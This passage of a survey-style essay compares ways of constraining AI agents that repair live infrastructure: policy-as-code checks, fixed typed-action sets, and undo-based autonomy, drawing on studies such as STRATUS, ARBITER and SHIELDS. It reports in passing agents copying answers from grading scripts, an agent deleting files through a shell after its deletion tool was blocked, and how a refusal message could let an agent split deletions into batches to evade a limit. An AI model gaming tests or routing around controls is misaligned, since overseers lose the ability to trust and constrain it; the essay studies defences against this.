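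The evidence that the removals did no harm is weaker. Barbieri and colleagues compared each plan with what human analysts had done in the same incident and found that the checked plans kept every step they had shared with the analysts. But none of the 466 removed actions appeared in the analysts' records for those incidents, so removing them couldn't have lowered the score. Some of the 431 removed restorations might have been useful, but the comparison couldn't show this because the records contained no restorations.

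The analysts' own plans broke no rules, but this comparison is also limited because the study had no approval logs and inferred their approvals from the types of task in their records. The engine can send unapproved actions to a person instead of removing them. That seems better for remediation, since an action that lacks only approval may still be the right one.

### IaC-Guard-V: repairs that look right

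A policy check can also test whether a repair fixes the problem that prompted it. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) gave three models 70 faulty infrastructure files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. Each file broke a different Checkov rule. A repair passed if the new file was readable, no longer broke the target rule and broke no new ones. Chauhan also measured how much of the file each repair changed, but set no limit on it.

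One Terraform file described servers with unencrypted disks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by changing a different setting, so that new servers would have no public internet address. The edit was valid and looked like a security improvement, so a tired reviewer might well have approved it. Checkov still reported the missing encryption, and after the model received that result, it added the right setting on its second attempt.

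Across 630 runs, Chauhan compared three methods: a general request to fix the file, a request that named the broken rule and the resource, and a loop that returned failed results to the model for up to two more attempts. Every Terraform repair was readable, but only 32 to 50 per cent passed all the tests with a single attempt, depending on the model and the request, compared with 68 to 92 per cent with the loop. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the three models, passed more often with the loop than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it.

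Failed repairs often broke no new rules. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the general request, 27 of its 50 Terraform repairs left the target problem in place, and none introduced another. A team with a long list of old violations might choose to block only new ones, and such a check would have passed all 27. All three models did worse on Terraform when the request named the rule. Chauhan suspects that the required output format caused errors and that the models concentrated on one resource and missed others with the same fault.

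The success rates with the loop need some caution. The faulty files, the hints to the models and the test results all came from Checkov, so a pass means that Checkov no longer reports a fault. Chauhan didn't deploy the repairs. The file in the encryption example is a template for starting new servers, so even the correct edit wouldn't encrypt the disks of servers already running.

### What the rules don't cover

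Rules cover only what someone thought to write down. Neither snapshot rule covers the lawyers' emailed request, and a rule would not stop a permitted type of repair that was based on a wrong diagnosis.

Even rules that look complete can have gaps. Open Policy Agent's tutorial assigns points to only two types of resource, so a change that deleted a database would score zero and pass. The tutorial's ban on changes to access permissions covers only resources of the type "aws_iam", but Terraform's names for these resources are longer, such as "aws_iam_role", so the ban would never apply. This is only a teaching example, but a similar mistake in a real system could go unnoticed for years. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, the company's hosted service treats an empty list of violations as a pass, so a rule that checks for the wrong name gives the same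 result as one that finds no problem.

Supporters of policy checks have two good replies. An organisation can test each rule on a change the rule should reject, which would have exposed the "aws_iam" mistake at once. It can also deny all changes by default and write rules for the ones it allows. Supporters of fixed sets of actions take this idea further.

Written rules can cover more of an organisation's policy for some agents than for others. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 requirements for a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary software could enforce 74 per cent of these, nearly all with simple checks. Most of the rest involved tone, invented facts or common sense.

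Those agents had narrow jobs and few tools. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents, which can run almost any command. They found 1,127 instructions that software could in principle check, but only 26 per cent spelled out everything a rule would need. Most of the others referred to something in the project, such as "the full test suite", and some depended on the current task, such as "without approval". A remediation agent with a command line is more like these coding agents, so the lower figure of 26 per cent is probably the better guide to the share of its instructions that an engineer could turn into rules without further research.

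### When rules block good repairs

Automatic rules can block harmful changes at night, but they could also block the repair of a failing payment service and prolong the failure. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into the policy language Cedar. They then applied the result to recordings of the agent's work. On ordinary tasks, it blocked between 94 and 100 per cent of the runs in which the agent tried to write anything. They interpret this as broad coverage of the policy. It could equally mean that the system is unusable, although the recorded agents had no chance to respond to a refusal. In their field testing, they found that overly strict rules lead developers to turn the protection off.

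Agents are much more likely to comply when each refusal comes with a reason. When Zheng and colleagues' checker returned only a generic error, the agent complied in 31 per cent of detected cases, compared with 98 per cent when the checker also gave the reason. Hong and colleagues found that their agents completed at least as many tasks with enforced rules as without them. They suggest that a clear refusal lets an agent try a safer way instead of finishing with the wrong result.

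But an explanation can also help an agent get around a rule. A refusal message such as "31 deletions, limit is 15" could prompt an agent to delete the same snapshots in three batches. To prevent this, the engine has to keep a record of earlier actions, which Mondl and colleagues note Cedar doesn't do by itself. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that tracks an agent's calls over a whole task and explains each refusal. With a limit of 15 deletions per task, such an engine could stop the second batch.

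### Rules drafted by a model

Writing rules takes time, so organisations may ask a model to draft them. This can recreate the original problem, because the model again has to turn ordinary language into exact code. In an example from *ARPaCCino* (2025), a user asks for a rule that allows only virtual machines with four cores. The model's rule checks only machines in the main part of a Terraform configuration. Terraform users often put resources in reusable parts called modules, and the rule would allow a 64-core machine in a module.

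A second model can check the draft, but it may miss this kind of error. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests a method that translates each rule back into ordinary language for comparison with the original sentence. The method found 24 or 26 of 31 errors, depending on which model made the comparison. The faulty rules it missed had lost a condition or named the wrong object, but their wording stayed close to the original.

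Mostofa and colleagues had models write access rules for 228 software projects, using the projects' code and documentation. After automatic repairs, at least 99 per cent of the resulting policies were valid. The researchers then compared the policies' decisions with expected answers generated by another model. Policies written in Rego matched these answers only 76 to 80 per cent of the time. Some of the expected answers were wrong, though human reviewers confirmed more than nine in ten of those they sampled.

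People often write faulty policies too. Between 41 and 56 per cent of the projects' existing policies, depending on the language, failed the official validation tool. A model's draft policy is also easier to test than its repair script, because nobody needs the policy in the middle of an incident. Engineers can run it for a few weeks without letting it block anything and compare its results with their own judgments.

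## The view that agents should choose only from a fixed set of actions

On this view, people should decide in advance what an agent can do to a live system, build and test each action, and let the agent choose only from that set, filling in details such as the name of a service. Because the agent can't write free-form commands, it can't write a destructive one. Actions outside the set can't run, so blocking them doesn't depend on a policy engine recognising a bad change among everything a model might write.

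Engineers used similar fixed sets of actions before they had agents. In the O'Reilly article *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) recommends giving every service one or two prepared actions that help in many kinds of outage, such as returning to an earlier release or moving traffic away from a broken copy. Google has applied the idea to agents. In *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, Carlesso (2026) describes a simulated incident in which, according to Google Cloud, the agent selects from "strictly typed tools" instead of writing scripts. A typed tool accepts only certain kinds of input, so a tool for restarting a task might accept a task's name but not a command.

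The fixed set of actions must also be the agent's only way to act on the system. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that blocking an agent's file-deletion tool achieved little, because the agent could still delete files from a shell.

### Seven actions and four effect types

Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, works the idea out in detail for applications made of microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. The model is the database. Applications send a database queries and don't write to its memory directly, and Bindschaedler wants a similar layer between agents and infrastructure. The layer offers seven actions:

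| Action | What it does | Effect type | How to undo or repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Restarts a service | Restartable | Run it again |
| Drain | Moves traffic away from a service | Compensatable | RestoreTraffic |
| RestoreTraffic | Sends the traffic back | Reversible | Drain |
| CircuitBreak | Cuts off an unstable dependency | Reversible | Reset to the default |
| RateLimit | Caps the requests a service receives | Reversible | Remove the limit |
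| Scale | Adds or removes copies of a service | Reversible | Scale by the opposite number |
| RollbackConfig | Restores an earlier configuration | Compensatable | Put back the configuration it replaced |

The effect type determines what the system does if a repair fails partway. A restartable action can safely run twice, so the system tries it again. A reversible action has an exact opposite that software can apply automatically, such as removing three copies it has just added. A compensatable action needs an undo step in the plan, so a plan that drains traffic from a service must also include a step to restore it. An irreversible action cannot be undone. The standard set contains no irreversible actions, and the system blocks any that an organisation adds until an operator authorises it through a separate emergency ("break-glass") procedure.

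These types describe how to recover from an action, but an action that is easy to reverse can still do harm before it is reversed. An agent could remove five of a payment service's six copies and add them back a minute later, but customers would be unable to pay during that minute. The risk also depends on what else is happening. Google Cloud gives the example of a rollback, which is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration.

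*L3M* (2026), a later design, rates a tool with several effects by the one that is hardest to undo, so a tool with one reversible and one irreversible effect counts as irreversible. It also has a separate class for cases where software can restore the agent's own state but the outside world may already have seen the result.

### From a fault to a repair

Suppose a payment service starts returning errors. Bindschaedler's system first works out which services a repair may touch. It reads traces, which record the path of each request through the application, and builds a map of which services call which. It follows the calls from the payment service to the services it depends on, then produces a list called a recovery group and an order for restarting the services in it. Services that receive calls restart before the services that call them. If a service has more than 20 callers, the system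 requires the plan to drain that service's traffic before restarting it. A group can contain at most 30 services, and the system flags larger ones for a person to review.

This step doesn't use a language model. Bindschaedler uses recent traffic because the connections change whenever engineers switch on a feature or redirect customers. Through these connections, restarting one service can affect many. In traces from the Chinese company Alibaba, the typical number was eight and the highest was 177.

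GPT-4 then plays three roles. As a diagnosis agent, it reads data and proposes a cause. As a planner, it writes a transaction, an ordered list of actions such as "drain payments, restart payments, restore traffic". The transaction also lists the resources it will touch, the conditions that must hold when it runs, and what to do if a step fails. As a verifier, it reviews plans that have passed the automatic checks.

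A small trusted program, the microkernel, makes those checks and is the only part of the system that can change anything. It tests whether the agent has permission for each action, whether every target belongs to the recovery group, whether the effects are acceptable, and whether another repair is using the same resources. If a test fails, the microkernel returns a specific reason, such as the shopping-cart service being outside the group. The planner can then correct the plan, with up to three attempts.

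The microkernel runs an approved plan one step at a time and keeps a journal so that it can finish or reverse the work after a crash. If a step fails, it can reverse the earlier steps by applying their opposites or by running the undo steps in the plan. If an undo step also fails, the system alerts a person. Every step affects real traffic immediately, so a repair may affect customers even if the system later reverses it.

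All of this depends on the map's accuracy. For a test application with known dependencies, the inferred groups contained no false dependencies but missed 6 per cent of the real ones. When a system records only half its traces, the map shows 46 per cent of the connections. Bindschaedler considers a group that is too small more dangerous than one that is too large. The microkernel has no way to detect a misplaced boundary when enforcing it.

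### Measuring harm

Bindschaedler compared agents that had ordinary command-line tools with agents limited to the seven actions. An action counted as harmful if it raised the error rate, or the response time for the slowest 1 per cent of requests, by more than 10 per cent for over 30 seconds, compared with the minute before the agent first acted. The first five seconds after an action didn't count, because a restart always causes a brief disturbance.

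| Agent's tools | Simulation, 100 incidents each | Live social-network application | Live hotel application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw command-line tools | 77% harmful | 90% of 30 | Not tested |
| Typed actions | 24% harmful | 0 of 30 | Not tested |
| Typed actions and a verifier | 4% harmful | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

Finding no harm from typed actions in 30 incidents is consistent with a true rate of harm anywhere from 0 to about 12 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval. If typed actions caused harm in 11.6 per cent of incidents, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be 0.884^30, or about 2.5 per cent. The interval excludes only rates that would make the result even less likely. Bindschaedler also ran 100 live incidents with five kinds of fault and again found no harm, which puts the upper limit at about 4 per cent by the same calculation.

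The difference between 27 harmful incidents out of 30 and none is too large to be due to luck, so the typed actions clearly helped in these tests. It is less certain how much they would help elsewhere. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might do far less damage with raw tools. The two applications have only ten and eight services and handled about 30 requests a second. Bindschaedler also assumes that agents make honest mistakes and leaves out attackers who plant instructions in the data an agent reads.

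The simulated figures are weaker evidence, because Bindschaedler wrote the model of harm behind them and calibrated it to the agents' behaviour. According to the paper, the simulation finds more harm than the live tests because it assumes the worst about how trouble spreads from busy services. That explanation fits the typed actions, for which the simulated figure was 24 per cent and the live figure was zero, but raw tools did more harm in the live tests than in the simulation. The 24 per cent is still a useful warning that an agent can do damage with actions from an approved list. The further fall to 4 per cent came from having a language model give a second opinion, and typed actions were supposed to make that kind of judgement less important.

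The definition of harm also leaves out some of the worst accidents. The snapshot script, for instance, would count as harmless, because deleting old snapshots doesn't slow the shop down. None of the seven actions can delete data, so this gap hardly affects the results for typed actions, but it could make the figure for raw tools too low.

### Wrong choices from an approved list

An agent limited to a fixed set of actions can still pick the wrong action or the wrong target. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested a security agent that could choose from six kinds of action, such as blocking a network address, stopping a process or disabling a user's account. Ordinary software turned each choice into a command. The agent used a small model running on a laptop-class machine and proposed 41 actions across three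 simulated attacks.

In the first attack, someone tried to guess passwords, and 36 times the agent correctly chose to block the attacker's address. In the second, it correctly chose to stop a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The software would have refused the command because the target had the wrong format. In the third, an intruder used a valid account. The agent should have disabled the account, but four times it proposed blocking the intruder's address.

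Koutidis and colleagues count the third case as a success for the fixed list because the agent could choose only an approved action. But an intruder who still has a working account can come back from another address. The format check has a similar weakness, because an important customer's address looks as valid as an attacker's. In the test, every action waited for a person's approval and none ran. The list also includes deleting a file, so the actions in a fixed set aren't necessarily reversible.

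Newer models seem to stay within a fixed set of actions quite easily. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a system for Kubernetes with four actions: add one copy of a program, give it slightly more processor time, move one copy off a crowded machine, or return to an earlier release. Each action has a fixed size limit. The system's checks allowed 77 of 78 recorded outputs from three Claude models and rejected one, which asked for three extra copies when the limit was one. They also rejected all 11 hostile or malformed inputs, including a request to delete a whole section of the cluster.

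The researchers also tested whether ARBITER chose the right repair. They installed a faulty release of a web server and compared ARBITER's rule-based planner with Kubernetes' standard autoscaler. When the fault used extra processor time, the autoscaler ran five copies of the faulty program, while ARBITER restored the earlier release in all ten runs. Three Claude models given the same evidence offline made the same choice as ARBITER every time.

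In another test, the slow responses appeared at the front of the application, but a service further back caused them. Claude Sonnet chose the right service in all five runs, partly because a separate check blocked any attempt to give more resources to the front. The slowest requests still took longer than with the autoscaler, which never changed that service. Habibi and Leon-Garcia attribute this to the time the model needed, and present the result as evidence about choosing targets, not about speed. ARBITER also requires approval for every action, although the experimenters approved valid plans automatically.

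### The network agents that damaged nothing

In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result about harm. They gave the same model the same tasks on an emulated network that carried services for many customers, and varied only the model's tools. These ranged from a raw shell to a typed interface, through which the agent asked for a service and software configured all the devices involved, tested the result and rolled back the changes if the test failed.

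One task was to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. The agent with the shell failed in all six runs, completing about 85 per cent of the connections each time before reaching its limit of 40 steps. The agent with the typed interface succeeded in all six, taking three steps and processing about a ninth as much text. When the researchers made the network unreliable during a simpler task, the shell agent scored 0 of 4 and the typed-interface agent scored 4 of 4. Part of that advantage came from a control channel that bypassed the unreliable links, so the typed-interface agent had less need to read a broken network.

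But neither agent damaged another customer's service, nor did agents with tools between these extremes. The agent with the raw shell completed 30 runs over three tests without any such damage, whereas Bindschaedler's agents with raw tools caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents.

The systems around the agents probably explain most of the difference. In Bindschaedler's applications, services depend on one another, so restarting one can make its callers fail. Bracciale and colleagues kept each customer's traffic in a separate routing table, so even customers who used the same addresses couldn't interfere with each other. The agents also tended to abandon a task they couldn't finish instead of trying something drastic. The two studies also measured harm differently. Bindschaedler counts a 40-second slowdown as harm, while the network study checked whether existing services still worked after the agent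 had acted.

The network study suggests that isolation, such as separate accounts for staging and production, can prevent some of the accidents that typed actions are meant to prevent. It gives no evidence that raw tools are safe where systems share parts. The researchers expect a different result for equipment that holds rules for several customers, because one careless command could clear every customer's rules.

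Thirty runs can't support strong claims about safety either. The researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, under which the true failure rate after a series of runs with no failures is probably below three divided by the number of runs. To show that damage occurs in less than 1 per cent of runs, they would need about 300 runs without damage for each set of tools. Network operators want a rate closer to one failure in 100,000.

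### Separating reading from writing

A less restrictive design lets an agent investigate freely and limits only its changes. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between four agents. An Observer decides what to do next but can't run anything. A Probe runs commands that only read data, such as those that list programs or fetch logs. An Executor makes changes, but only with commands that match one of 47 approved patterns, and it can ask for one more reading before it acts. A fourth agent condenses the output for the Observer.

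Approved patterns are looser than typed actions. A pattern determines which commands may run, while an effect type also records how to recover from them. But patterns let the Executor attempt repairs that Bindschaedler's seven actions don't cover.

The researchers tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a set of 86 tasks involving faults in live test applications, 13 of which required a repair. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI completed seven of the 13 repair tasks. STRATUS, which can undo failed repairs, completed three, and a basic agent completed one. Yang, Chen and colleagues conclude that safety limits can improve an agent's performance, because the agent has to gather evidence before it changes anything and is less likely to make the fault worse.

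This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. AOI also manages memory differently and condenses long outputs, either of which could help a small model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, repaired 10 of the 13 using the basic agent without separation. The study measured completed tasks, not harm, so it doesn't estimate how many bad changes the separation prevented.

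### The price of a short list

Limiting an agent to a fixed set of actions makes it less flexible, most obviously when a fault needs a repair that nobody has built. Bindschaedler's agent can restart a service or restore its configuration but can't patch a faulty program, repair damaged data or grant a missing database permission. The missing firewall rule in Takayama's demonstration of AWS's agent was a similar case.

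An organisation can add actions to Bindschaedler's set, but for each one its engineers must declare the effect type, provide a way to undo the action, and specify which resources it locks so that two repairs can't collide. This takes work, and some actions don't fit the scheme well. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) divides permitted repairs into low-risk ones with a well-tested rollback and high-risk ones, such as changing the structure of a database. As the set grows, it is likely to contain more high-risk actions.

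Experiments on office work suggest how much agents lose when they can choose only from a fixed set of actions. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh et al., 2026) compared agents that could use only a shell with agents that had typed tools. On tasks from a simulated software company, the shell-only agents scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher, even though the researchers had built 60 typed tools for those tasks. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, they scored 5 to 7 points higher.

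This seems to contradict the network study, where typed requests did far better than a shell. The results probably differ because the network researchers had built a request that fitted the task almost exactly, while the office agents had to combine general-purpose tools for each task. A fixed set of actions works well for faults that its builders expected. The office study also shows a drawback of flexibility, because during development, agents with a shell sometimes copied answers from the grading scripts instead of doing the work, until the researchers blocked access.

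Mak and colleagues recommend giving the agent a shell if the organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs. Where policy requires a fixed list of actions, they recommend a compromise in which the model writes a program that can call only approved tools. This used less text than calling the tools one by one, but generally scored lower than the shell. It would also bring back some of the danger that a fixed list is meant to prevent, because a program that calls an approved "delete snapshot" tool in a loop can delete the wrong 19 snapshots.

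Using a language model slows some recoveries, but restricting it to typed actions adds almost no further delay. Many services restart themselves when they fail, and those in Bindschaedler's test recovered in about 10 seconds without an agent and about 23 seconds with one. The models took 13 of the 23 seconds and the microkernel took a tenth of a second. For services that receive outside traffic, where faults take longer to detect, the agent was about two seconds faster than the automatic restart. An organisation could let simple restarts happen automatically and call the agent only when a restart fails.

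### Snapshot deletion as a typed action

Bindschaedler's agent couldn't run the snapshot script, because none of the seven actions deletes anything. A company that wanted an agent to clear out old snapshots would have to add an action. It might look like this:

```
DeleteOldSnapshots(database="orders-staging", older_than_days=30)
```

The agent would choose only the database and the age. Engineers would write the code that finds the matching snapshots, and could test it on a storage account that contained both staging and production copies. The agent would no longer decide how to recognise a staging snapshot, which is where the original script went wrong. An action that deleted one named snapshot at a time would offer much less protection, because the agent would still compile the list of names and could include the same 19 production snapshots.

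The company would then have to declare the action's effect type. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), another design for limiting agents, treats an effect as reversible only if the software holds a recent copy of the object and can restore it without outside help. Its example of an irreversible effect is deleting a file from a remote store that the software doesn't control. Deleting snapshots from a cloud provider's storage fits that description, so the microkernel would reject the plan until an operator authorised it.

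That operator would still need a preview of the deletions. Bindschaedler's method of limiting a repair's scope wouldn't help, because old snapshots receive no traffic and so never appear in traces. The company would have to set the boundary some other way, for instance with an account that holds only staging data.

It could also replace deletion with a reversible action that hides snapshots for 30 days before removing them. The agent could then hide old snapshots without asking anyone, and the company would pay for an extra month of storage. But the hidden production snapshots would be safe only if someone looked for one during that month.

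## The view that agents may act alone if changes can be undone

An agent could hide old snapshots without asking anyone because the company could restore them. Some engineers would extend this reasoning to most repairs. They would let an agent write its own changes and run them on a live system, as long as software could detect a bad change and return the system to its earlier state.

Supporters of this view point first to the number of faults. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *STRATUS* that a computing cluster can suffer hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures, and that software bugs and wrong settings are even more frequent. Engineers can hardly keep up if they have to make every decision. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel human review of an agent's decisions defeats the purpose of automation,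 because the agent is constantly waiting.

Another argument for this view is that undoing changes allows trial and error. Engineers often try a general repair, such as going back to last week's release, before they know the cause of a failure. These repairs are educated guesses, and some fail. An agent that can undo a failed guess can try another from the same starting point, so it doesn't have to be right the first time.

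### How STRATUS makes and reverses a repair

STRATUS is a research system that repairs applications running on Kubernetes without human help. It divides the work between four agents:

- The detection agent reads logs and other data from the system and identifies a failure.
- The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair, divides it into commands and runs them.
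- The undo agent reverses those commands if the repair fails.

A state machine, a fixed program with stages and rules for moving between them, determines which agent runs next. Language models choose what to do within a stage but can't change the order of the stages. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read data, and the state machine never lets the mitigation and undo agents run at the same time.

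After each attempt, STRATUS tests whether the original alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the system's components are healthy. It stops once all three tests pass, or after nine retries. In one trial, a service had started with the wrong program file. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so the agent kept looking. It found and corrected the mistake, and the next 120 requests all succeeded.

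STRATUS makes undo possible by saving the state of each object to a stack before a command changes it. If a repair fails, the undo agent works back through the stack, reversing the latest change first, which requires no judgement. Kubernetes makes this easier because it constantly adjusts the running programs to match a stored description, so restoring the old description is usually enough to restore the old arrangement.

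STRATUS is built for agents that act alone, but it still relies on automatic checks to block changes it couldn't undo. It rejects irreversible commands, such as deleting a namespace (a named section of a cluster) and everything in it. It makes some other destructive commands reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also rejects loops and chains of commands, because Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to check every expression a model might write. STRATUS would refuse a shell version of the snapshot script because of its loop, whichever snapshots the script selected.

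### Transactional no-regression

Chen and colleagues call their safety property transactional no-regression. It means that a repair never leaves the system worse than it was when the agents found the failure. To make "worse" precise, they give each state of the system a severity score:

```
severity = w1 × alerts
         + w2 × violated service agreements
         + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity.

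Each repair is a transaction, a series of at most 20 commands whose changes are either all kept or all undone. The mitigation agent first records the state of the system. It then runs the commands in order and compares the severity score before and after. If the score is no higher, the changes stay. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Let s0 be the state in which the detection agent found the failure. The property is that, for every state s outside a transaction in progress:

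```
severity(s) ≤ severity(s0)
```

This depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- Undo is faithful. If a repair takes the system from state a to state b, then undo(b) = a, exactly.
- Risk is bounded, because no transaction can exceed a fixed number of commands.

The proof goes step by step from s0, where the property is obviously true. Suppose it is true of some later state. If the next step only reads data, the state doesn't change. If the next step is a transaction whose changes stay, the severity at its end is no higher than at its start, which was within the limit. If the undo agent reverses the transaction, the system returns to the state at its start. No other agent can interfere, so the property remains true after every step. The cap on commands is meant to limit how long a repair can run before STRATUS checks the result, and the proof doesn't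 need it.

The property doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with some example scores:

| Repair | Severity during the repair | Result | Severity outside the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12, 18, 9 | Changes stay | 12, then 9 |
| Install a corrected version | 15, 22, 11 | Changes stay | 15, then 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15, then 15 |

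When the agent installs a faulty version, severity doubles before the undo agent acts. The other agents never receive the scores of 24 and 30, but customers would experience the problems those scores measure. Capping the number of commands doesn't limit the harm either, since a single command can stop every copy of a payment service.

A live system also changes for reasons unrelated to the agents. The proof assumes that severity stays the same while the diagnosis agent is reading, but a disk could fail during that time. A surge in traffic could end during a repair, making a useless or slightly harmful change look like a success. The property is best understood as a limit on what the agents' own changes can do, and it holds only if undo is faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, especially for data inside an application and for effects on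 outside systems.

### What undo added in the tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and in ITBench, a similar set of tasks. They also tested a version that got only one attempt per problem and a version that could retry but not undo its changes. In the second of these, each new attempt started from the state the previous one had left. All three versions used GPT-4o.

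| Version of STRATUS | Solved on AIOpsLab, of 13 | Solved on ITBench, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, repeated attempts helped very little unless the agent could undo the failed ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that each failed repair makes the system harder to fix. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80 per cent of the problems, and at least five times on more than 30 per cent.

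The ability to undo changes made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failed programs removed the fault, because the software that injected it couldn't identify a program after a restart. A restart probably wouldn't fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. Many of the agent's mistakes on ITBench were also easy to correct. For instance, it sometimes set Kubernetes to use a program version that didn't exist, then fixed the name on its next attempt.

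The AIOpsLab result is still decent evidence that undo helps with harder repairs, although it comes from only 13 problems. The scores also varied with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. STRATUS solved 69 per cent of the problems at a temperature of 0, 51 per cent at 0.2 and 56 per cent at 0.6. But even its worst result, 33 per cent at 0.8, was better than the 23 per cent it solved without undo. STRATUS did much worse with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because undo can't supply a good repair if the model never generates one.

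STRATUS spent an average of 812 seconds, or nearly 14 minutes, on each AIOpsLab problem when it could retry, compared with 73 seconds when it had only one attempt. On ITBench it took almost 29 minutes. An engineer on call could often join an incident within that time, which weakens the argument that people are too slow. Newer models may well need fewer attempts. The main results are success rates, times, steps and costs, so they don't show how much harm the failed attempts did before STRATUS reversed them.

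### Trying a change on a few customers first

An organisation can reduce that harm with a staged rollout, which applies a change to a small share of traffic before the rest. Engineers call the first stage a canary.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 payments a minute and a faulty change makes every payment fail. If the software takes five minutes to detect and reverse the change, 5,000 payments fail. If the change had reached only 1 per cent of traffic, 50 payments would have failed. The usual method is to raise the share of traffic in steps, perhaps 1, 10, 50 and then 100 per cent, with a health check at each step. The check might compare the error rate and response time of the changed copies of the service with those of the unchanged ones. If the changed copies do worse by more than a set amount, the software sends their traffic back to the old version.

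This comparison also handles the traffic surge, because both groups of copies go through it together. An agent that only compares severity before and after its repair lacks that advantage.

But a small trial can miss a less serious fault. If the change makes one payment in 200 fail, a trial on 1 per cent of traffic will produce about one failure every 20 minutes, which is easy to mistake for chance. Some faults also take time to appear. A release that slowly fills a server's memory may pass a ten-minute trial and bring the service down two hours later. Longer trials catch more faults, but when the repair works, most customers wait longer for it.

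Staged rollout suits services that run as many identical copies. It is much harder to use when changing the structure of a shared database, because the change affects every copy of the service at once.

Health checks can also trigger a rollback without a staged rollout. For example, while CloudFormation applies an update, it can monitor alarms the customer has chosen and restore the earlier settings if one goes off. But the rollback may fail, for instance if the new version of a program has saved data in a format the old version can't read.

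Some actions can't be reversed, and the best available response is a compensating action, which makes up for an effect without removing it. A shop that charges a customer twice can refund the second charge, but the customer's bank statement will still show both charges and the refund, and the customer may have gone over an overdraft limit before the refund arrived.

Chen and colleagues accept that some operations need compensation instead of a simple undo. Strictly, compensation breaks their assumption of faithful undo, because it doesn't return the system to its exact earlier state. Their proof would still work under the weaker assumption that severity after the undo is no higher than it was before the repair. A refund could easily meet that condition, because their measure of severity includes alerts, service agreements and machines but not overdrawn customers.

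If the agent writes the compensating action after something has gone wrong, that action is another generated change, made in a hurry on a system that is already failing. Bindschaedler's requirement that a plan include compensating actions from the start seems much safer, because engineers or software can check them before the repair begins.

### SHIELDS: repeated attempts without formal rollback

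Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELDS*, describe a system that relies on repeated attempts and a safety review. It hardens operating systems, which means changing their settings to give intruders fewer ways in. The settings come from checklists that the US Defense Information Systems Agency updates every quarter. A scanner called OpenSCAP compares a machine with a checklist and reports each failure as a finding. SHIELDS then deals with the findings one by one:

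1. A triage agent decides whether to repair the finding, discard it or leave it for a person. A fixed filter always excludes rules about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could destroy data or stop the machine from starting.
2. A remedy agent proposes a fix.
3. A review agent judges the quality of the fix, and a QA (quality assurance) agent considers whether it might disrupt the rest of the system. Either can reject it.
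4. If both approve, the remedy agent runs commands to carry out the fix, and OpenSCAP tests the machine against that rule again.
5. If a reviewer rejects the fix or the test fails, the remedy agent tries again with the reasons in its prompt, up to three attempts in all.

Hamara and colleagues tested six models on three virtual machines with about 25, 80 and 250 findings. At best, a model fixed 73 per cent of the findings. The largest model, with about 400 billion parameters, did worse on two of the three machines than a model almost 20 times smaller. Most successful fixes came on the first pass through the findings, and passes beyond the third usually added none.

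A fix counts as a success if the scanner no longer reports the finding. The scan after each fix covers only one rule, so it would miss a fix that broke another rule or stopped a program from working. Hardening can easily have such effects. For example, turning off an outdated way of connecting to a server improves security but cuts off any old program that still uses it. Hamara and colleagues want future versions of the reviewing agents to take account of the software each machine is meant to run. Until then, a company can learn little from the 73 per cent fix rate about how many of its working servers SHIELDS might disrupt.

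They also list a formal rollback system as future work. The process does not reverse a failed attempt before the next one begins, so leftover changes could interfere with later attempts. The version of STRATUS without undo worked the same way, and it solved three AIOpsLab problems instead of nine. The safety review may prevent some failed attempts, but each test uses the same model for all four roles, so a reviewer could make the same mistake about a setting as the remedy agent.

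In the experiments, every run started from a clean copy of the virtual machine. A company could similarly save a copy of a server before SHIELDS changed it. Restoring that copy would undo SHIELDS's changes to the settings, but would also delete any orders or messages the server had stored since then. Rollback is therefore much simpler for a server that keeps its data elsewhere.

### What AWS announced in December 2026

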